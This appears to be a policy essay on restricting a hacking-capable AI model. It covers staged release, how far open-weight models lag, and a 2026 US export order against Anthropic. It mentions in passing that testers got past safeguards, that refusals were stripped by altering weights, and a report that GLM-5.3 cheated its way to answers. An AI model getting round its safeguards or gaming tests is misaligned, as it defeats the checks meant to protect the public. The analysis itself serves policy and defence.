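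Detection can limit the harm even after an attacker has received one answer. The developer may learn from its records which system the attacker asked about and warn the owner. It can also see how the attacker got past the classifier and block that method. The records may also help the police identify a suspect. All of this depends on speed. An exploit can do its damage within minutes, while growing a virus takes weeks or months, which gives investigators time to intervene.

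A quick ban also achieves little if detection is slow. In the Mythos Preview breach, Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of the tip, but the contractors had already had it for about two weeks.

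## Staged release and how long a restriction lasts

A developer that expects to detect some misuse too late can use a staged release, which limits who gets a new model in its first months and then widens access in steps. The developer hopes to learn about the model's dangers while few people have it, and to give possible victims time to prepare.

A developer can stage a release by size, publishing small versions of a model before larger and more capable ones. It can stage the release by audience, giving the full model to a few organisations first and to more later. It can also stage the release by capability, giving everyone the model with some tasks blocked and unblocking them as the safeguards improve.

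### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, but GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Many researchers thought at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the risk.

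When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and staged the release by audience, admitting customers to its API from a waiting list until November 2021. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could see how people misused it, which included spam for dubious medical products as well as the political disinformation it had feared most. In July 2022, an international research project published BLOOM, an open-weight model of about the same size. OpenAI still kept GPT-3's weights private, but after about two years anyone could download a model of that scale, so how long the restriction mattered depended on when someone else could afford to train one.

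### The Mythos releases

Anthropic staged the release of its Mythos models by both audience and capability. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them, and puts Anthropic's subsidy for their use of the model at $100 million.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it |
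|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with cybersecurity requests blocked | Everyone |
| 21 August | Code scans by Mythos 5, without direct access to the model | Companies with an Enterprise plan |
| October | Mythos models at three levels of access | Vetted organisations and individuals |

The June group came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

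The same announcement says that a general release would need safeguards strong and precise enough to separate harmful from helpful security work, and that no developer Anthropic knew of had built them. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that lacked that precision, relying instead on the wide safety margin in its classifiers.

### What defenders did with the interval

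According to Anthropic, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. Firefox is the clearest example of repairs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, which is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase both to the new model and to big improvements in how its engineers steered and combined models and filtered out false reports.

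Most open-source projects don't have a paid security team like Mozilla's, and their results were much worse. By 22 May, their maintainers had fixed 97 of the possible flaws Mythos Preview had found, or about 0.4%. The share of real flaws they fixed must be higher, because nobody had checked most of the findings and some will be false alarms. But checking the findings adds to the delay, and in October Anthropic still had most of them to check.

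Mythos Preview made it easy to find flaws, but not to fix them. Somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the maintainer privately, write and test a patch, and send it to users, who then have to install it. Anthropic calls verifying, disclosing and patching the new bottleneck. Many partners now have Mythos write the patches too, but it cannot make users such as hospitals restart their servers to install them. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites a Verizon report in which the median time companies took to patch critical bugs rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025.

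Those 43 days are dangerous because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Working backwards from a patch to an attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for 8 of them on its own. It also built 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, working from 21 patches to the core of Windows without the source code. Axios quotes a security researcher who saw an attacker produce a working exploit nine hours after a flaw was disclosed. A patch therefore protects people who install it quickly, but can leave everyone else worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

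### Measuring the open-weight lag

A restriction on one company's model matters little once anyone can download a comparable model. Researchers therefore try to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. It compared models using a single score that combines the results of many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Epoch resampled its benchmark results at random many times, recalculated the scores each time, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

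This test is generous to open-weight models. If Epoch had required them to score higher outright, the average would have been six months. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google released five months before Kimi K2.6. Epoch adds that even six months may be too short an estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers cannot practise on, and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

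Open-weight models could lag closed ones by a different amount in hacking than in general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on these as the best closed models of February, four months earlier. The second is a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. One of these networks has about 20 machines, and the attack requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

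AISI trusts the network result less because it rests on fewer tests, and because a model may get stuck for lack of persistence rather than hacking skill. The networks also have no active defenders. Both lags are shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured during most of 2025. Lyptus Research, which rated hacking tasks by how long they take human experts, found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

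Adding each lag to 7 April gives a rough forecast of when people could download something as capable as Mythos Preview.

| Measure | Lag | Forecast date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, generous test | 4 months | Early August |
| General capability, strict test | 6 months | Early October |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 months | Early August |
| Hacking tasks rated by human working time | 5.7 months | Late September |
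| Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | Early November |

The forecast assumes that open-weight developers would reproduce Mythos Preview's skills as quickly as they reproduced those of earlier models. AISI warns against that assumption because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

### The models that arrived

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 13 June. AISI's broad tests placed it level with models older than Mythos Preview, and CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. Some observers thought it had matched Mythos within ten weeks. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that it performed roughly in the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities in targeted tests, but finding a flaw in code that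 a tester has picked out is much easier than searching a whole program and then building an attack.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came next. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on ExploitBench, which uses 41 past flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published its weights about two weeks later. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and trained it in longer and more varied task environments. Z.ai deliberately had its model practise finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), whereas Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product. A developer that trains a model for a particular skill may catch up on it faster than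 general measures of progress suggest.

Anthropic ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 and concluded on 29 September that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference is 1.5 percentage points, less than the 2.3 or so that chance alone would typically produce. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work.

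Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that unrestricted models are dangerous. But it also benefits if Mythos Preview looks exceptional, and this result makes that model look less so. Outside tests support the claim that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models. CAISI reached that conclusion on 17 September, as Fasano and colleagues note. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated attacks run by the security company Irregular, each requiring several dependent steps. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

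Outside tests give less support to the claim that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that on an index of hacking skills alone, GLM-5.3 scored where the closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular examined successful runs from a test of finding planted flaws and found that code GLM-5.3 had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of them. Closed models also use memorised code, so this does not necessarily favour GLM-5.3, but it means that scores on well-known programs partly measure memory.

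The forecast therefore held up fairly well for building browser exploits, where an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview in a little under five months. Epoch's result suggests that the model had not caught up in hacking as a whole by then. Anthropic had expected more time. On 2 June it expected "many other AI companies" to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but on 29 September its researchers wrote that "those models have now arrived". The open-weight model came from one company rather than many, but one is enough to make the capability widely available, because anyone can download published weights.

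### How much time each group had

The interval was much shorter for defenders who joined later. If the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared on about 28 August, the first partners had 143 days. A typical company takes 43 days to install a critical patch, so a partner had to find, confirm and repair a flaw by about 16 July to protect half of its customers in time. The partners who joined on 2 June had 87 days, which left about six weeks to publish repairs. Companies that first used Mythos through its code scanner on 21 August had one week.

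The scanner runs on Mythos 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview, so these late arrivals got something that GLM-5.3's users may not have had. Each stronger closed model that developers release can begin another interval. A restriction protects a lead of some months over the models attackers can download, and the developer has to keep producing better models to maintain that lead.

Attackers with GLM-5.3 could also exploit slow patching. Epoch's researchers used the model to build working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the victim.

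### The dispute over the head start

Mozilla's engineers believe the interval was very valuable. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that security had long been a draw between attackers and defenders, and that a company could at best make attacks on its software very expensive. Now, it says, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The argument depends on a program having a limited number of flaws, which a team with a good enough model can work through. It applies best to a well-staffed project that can send updates straight to its users.

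By contrast, the security researcher Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that in the same months defenders were denied the most advanced model just as attackers got a nearly equivalent one with no restrictions. He expects criminals to start selling access to hosted copies of open-weight models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Some evidence supports the concern. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2.

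But defenders can download an open-weight model too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July. A defender without access to Mythos therefore has at least the same model as the attacker, and loses only what Mythos would have added. A company loses more if it lacks the hardware to run a model with 744 billion weights, or if its rules forbid it to use a Chinese one.

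Attackers and defenders are not on equal terms just because they have the same model. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. The patching figures support Papadatos's argument, at least for now. They also weaken the case for a long restriction on defenders, because slow organisations need the better model earlier than fast ones do.

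How widely the benefit spread depended on which organisations Anthropic chose. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and by June it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number. But a repair to Firefox or Windows also protects users who have no access to Mythos, so choosing the makers of widely used software was a sensible way to use a short interval. This did much less for companies whose programs nobody else uses, which had to wait for the scanner or for approval under the verification programme.

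Nobody can say how many attacks the restriction prevented, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April. But an unrestricted release would have given attackers the model on the same day as defenders, when maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws it could find.

### Narrowing a release later

Staged release usually expands access over time, but a developer that hosts its model can withdraw access later. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch and brought it back with a stricter classifier. OpenAI began with a government-approved preview of GPT-5.6 Sol and could have kept the model at that stage indefinitely.

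Z.ai also staged GLM-5.3 by audience, giving it only to selected security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough to test the model and perhaps to warn the makers of a few programs. But it is less than half the median time companies take to install a critical patch, so the delay could do little for most users of those programs.

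After publishing the weights, Z.ai could no longer narrow the release. The only safeguards left were the model's built-in refusals, which were weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic also altered the weights so that the model refused less while still performing most ordinary tasks. Z.ai can give its next model better safeguards, but anyone who prefers GLM-5.3 can keep using it.

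## Government orders to restrict a model

Neither Z.ai nor any government can withdraw GLM-5.3 now that people have downloaded its weights. A hosted model is easier to stop because a government has to order only one company to act. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

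### The June order

On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned to White House officials during a call about another matter that his researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

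Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

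The government and Anthropic agree that somebody got past the model's safeguards, but they disagree about how much it mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version, which came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally.

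That statement did not mention the exploit code that Fable 5 had also written. Anthropic acknowledged the code on 30 June but maintained that weaker models could write it too. Anyone with Amazon's report could repeat that comparison, but the government has published no test of its own. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). He cannot speak for the whole industry, but his view counts for more than Anthropic's.

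On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable 5. Officials could approve Mythos customers by name because there were so few of them, but Fable 5 was for the general public.

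Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Besides retraining its classifier, Anthropic made four commitments:

- to give government testers early access to new models and their safeguards
- to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the industry

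None of these commitments concerns nationality. The dispute was about a jailbreak, which would work as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The government restricted foreigners' access because it was using export law.

### Nationality as a criterion

As code, the rule about people would have been simpler than the reporting tool's export check.

```python
def may_use(user):
    return user.us_citizen or user.us_permanent_resident
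```

Anthropic had no reliable data for either field. A user's network address was no substitute, because it might show that she was in Boston but not whether she was an American or a student from Brazil.

Business customers made the problem harder because their requests often come from a program. A bank might build Fable 5 into a tool used by staff in ten countries, and Anthropic would see only the bank's API key. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that customers of a restricted model may have to find every internal tool and automated agent that could give a foreign employee access to it, even indirectly.

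With more time, a developer could collect the missing information. Nationality is easier to verify than purpose because governments issue documents that prove it, and Anthropic already checks passports for its vetted security users. Days after the order, Anthropic changed its privacy terms to allow requests for proof of identity, according to a sponsored post by the company QA on the website of ISACA, a professional association. But checking everyone would be expensive, since Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Wybitul's upper estimate is $2 per check, so if there were 300 million users, checking them would cost up to $600 million. The checks also wouldn't stop a foreign spy with a stolen American account.

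Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Under the order, Anthropic would have had to cut off the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but could have kept serving an American extortionist. Anthropic would also have had to lock out its own foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that it might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

### How export law works

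The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the government to control exports of goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. The order against Anthropic depended on four features of this system.

1. Technology includes information that somebody needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending it abroad is an export, even if nothing physical crosses a border.
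2. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague has in law exported it to Brazil.
3. BIS publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters can consult to see whether they need a licence.
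4. BIS can also tell a single company in an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.

BIS often sends such letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners, which Just Security calls unprecedented. Lutnick cited both a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule applies only to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The rule could justify denying access to a Chinese intelligence agency, but it could hardly justify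 denying access to a Canadian law firm.

According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The lack of outside review helps explain how the government could go from a phone call to a worldwide restriction in about a day.

### Weights, outputs and remote use

The law is much less clear about what Anthropic would be exporting when someone abroad uses Fable 5. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities.

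| What the government controls | Fit with export law | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because they are the technology itself | Foreign employees who can reach the file |
| Certain outputs | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed for a controlled item | Foreign users who receive such answers |
| Any remote use | Doubtful, because BIS has treated cloud software as a service | Every foreign user |

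The best legal argument therefore does the least to stop misuse, because a user can misuse the model without the weights ever leaving Anthropic's servers. Controlling outputs would address the danger most directly, since an exploit might well be information needed to carry out a cyberattack. However, Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not name any kind of output. If the government did control dangerous outputs, Anthropic would again have to rely on a classifier to recognise them.

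Controlling all remote use contradicts BIS's earlier guidance to companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but does not receive the weights. BIS also explained in 2016 that the ability to access technology is not by itself a release of it.

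The government will probably reply, according to the Harvard Law Review, that access to a model amounts to release because a user can copy the model through distillation. The Review's counterargument is that, for ordinary software, the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them. Distillation also requires thousands of answers, so the risk of copying could justify a licence for bulk use but not for every prompt that a foreigner sends.

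Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

### Congress and the November rule

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to restrict a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, including through a cloud service, where national security requires it. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. BIS would decide which items to cover, so it might try to include models. The bill was still awaiting a Senate vote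 in July and had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS went ahead without the bill. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it sells more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale doubts that every part of the rule is lawful, because BIS had supported the bill, apparently assuming that it lacked this authority.

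The November rule is nevertheless much easier to apply than the June order. It depends on where a corporate customer has its headquarters, which public records often show, and few customers rent that much computing power. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation.

The same rule removed the control on model weights that the Biden administration had added to the list in January 2025, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration had never enforced that control. The published rules now cover the chips that run AI models more tightly than before but no longer list the models' weights. If the Commerce Department wanted to restrict another model, it would probably have to send another letter.

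### Government-approved customers

The administration has also restricted models through requests. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CEPA, a research organisation that studies relations between Europe and the United States, reports that the administration had considered making these checks mandatory but dropped the idea.

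On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the administration's request and gave the government their names. It objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". OpenAI received no export order, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request, so its cooperation was not entirely voluntary. The limit was temporary, and by August Sol was OpenAI's general model.

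Nobody has published a clear account of how a company gets approval. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to new models, as one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing customers company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." The government also takes part in Anthropic's vetting for the highest level of access to Mythos.

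### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first evaluate the model and hold talks with the provider. If the provider does not comply with a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

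This power applies to a market, so a host could comply by refusing customers in the EU and would not need to ask anyone's nationality. Some people would get around the restriction, as Chinese companies allegedly did by using resellers to access Claude. The Commission could also order a company to stop distributing an open-weight model in Europe, but this would not affect existing copies.

### Models beyond the order's reach

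Orders like these work quickly because a few companies run the most capable models. One letter to Anthropic ended access for users in every country, including those who reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The government did not need to find any users or seize any computers. Anthropic was also likely to comply because it depended on the federal government. It has federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

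The order did not affect other companies' models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the Amazon demonstration. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help from Kimi the next day. An order achieves more against a model well ahead of its competitors, as Mythos Preview was in April, but only until open-weight models catch up.

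After the shutdown, Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that the case showed Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not depend on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. At the G7 summit in June, Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". CEPA argues that this would let Washington remove access at will, which encourages allies to look for alternatives. If allies build or adopt models outside American control, later orders will affect fewer people. But training a frontier model is expensive, so most countries will remain dependent for some time.

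### Unpublished standards

The Commerce Department didn't publish a standard, so other developers could not tell how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, or design their safeguards accordingly. Anthropic warned that if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for withdrawing a model, no frontier developer could release anything. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but its own tests had led it to expect that testers would keep finding such jailbreaks.

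Because the government hasn't published its reasons for the June order, outsiders also can't tell whether it was motivated by security or a political grudge. The Department of Defense had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. A federal judge struck down the supply-chain designation in August and wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling concerned another department's order, so it doesn't show that Lutnick acted from the same motive. The restriction on OpenAI's model two weeks later also suggests that the administration was worried about more than one company.

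The government can reasonably keep the details of a jailbreak secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but it could still publish the level of capability that concerns it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify technical thresholds and put models that exceed them in a temporary category that export law already provides for new items. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, as long as the law sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

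### The comparison with encryption

The United States has tried to restrict a dual-use computing technology before. It classified strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed permission to export it. When the encryption program PGP spread in the early 1990s, federal investigators looked into its release. The government had relaxed most of the export controls by the early 2000s. QA's post on the ISACA site argues that the controls failed because a government cannot control mathematics once researchers have published it and competitors can rebuild the programs.

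Encryption controls are a poor guide to what happens when a government orders a host to restrict a model. Encryption software ran on the user's own computer, so one leaked copy was enough to defeat the controls. Fable 5 users have no copy to leak, so the Commerce Department could end access in an evening. Encryption software was also much cheaper to rebuild, since a competent programmer could write a strong program from published papers, whereas few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

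Encryption also had a precise setting, key length, that exporters could reduce. In the 1990s, American companies commonly sold browsers with 40-bit keys abroad and 128-bit keys at home. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in about 13 days. Exporters could therefore weaken the encryption by a known amount without affecting the product's other functions. Anthropic has no comparable setting for reducing a model's hacking skill. Its closest equivalent to an export version is Fable 5 with its classifiers, and the government issued the order because somebody bypassed them.

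The comparison works much better for open-weight models, which spread the way PGP did. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter. A government could punish a company that hosted the model or a person who used it for a crime, but no single supplier could switch off everyone's copy.
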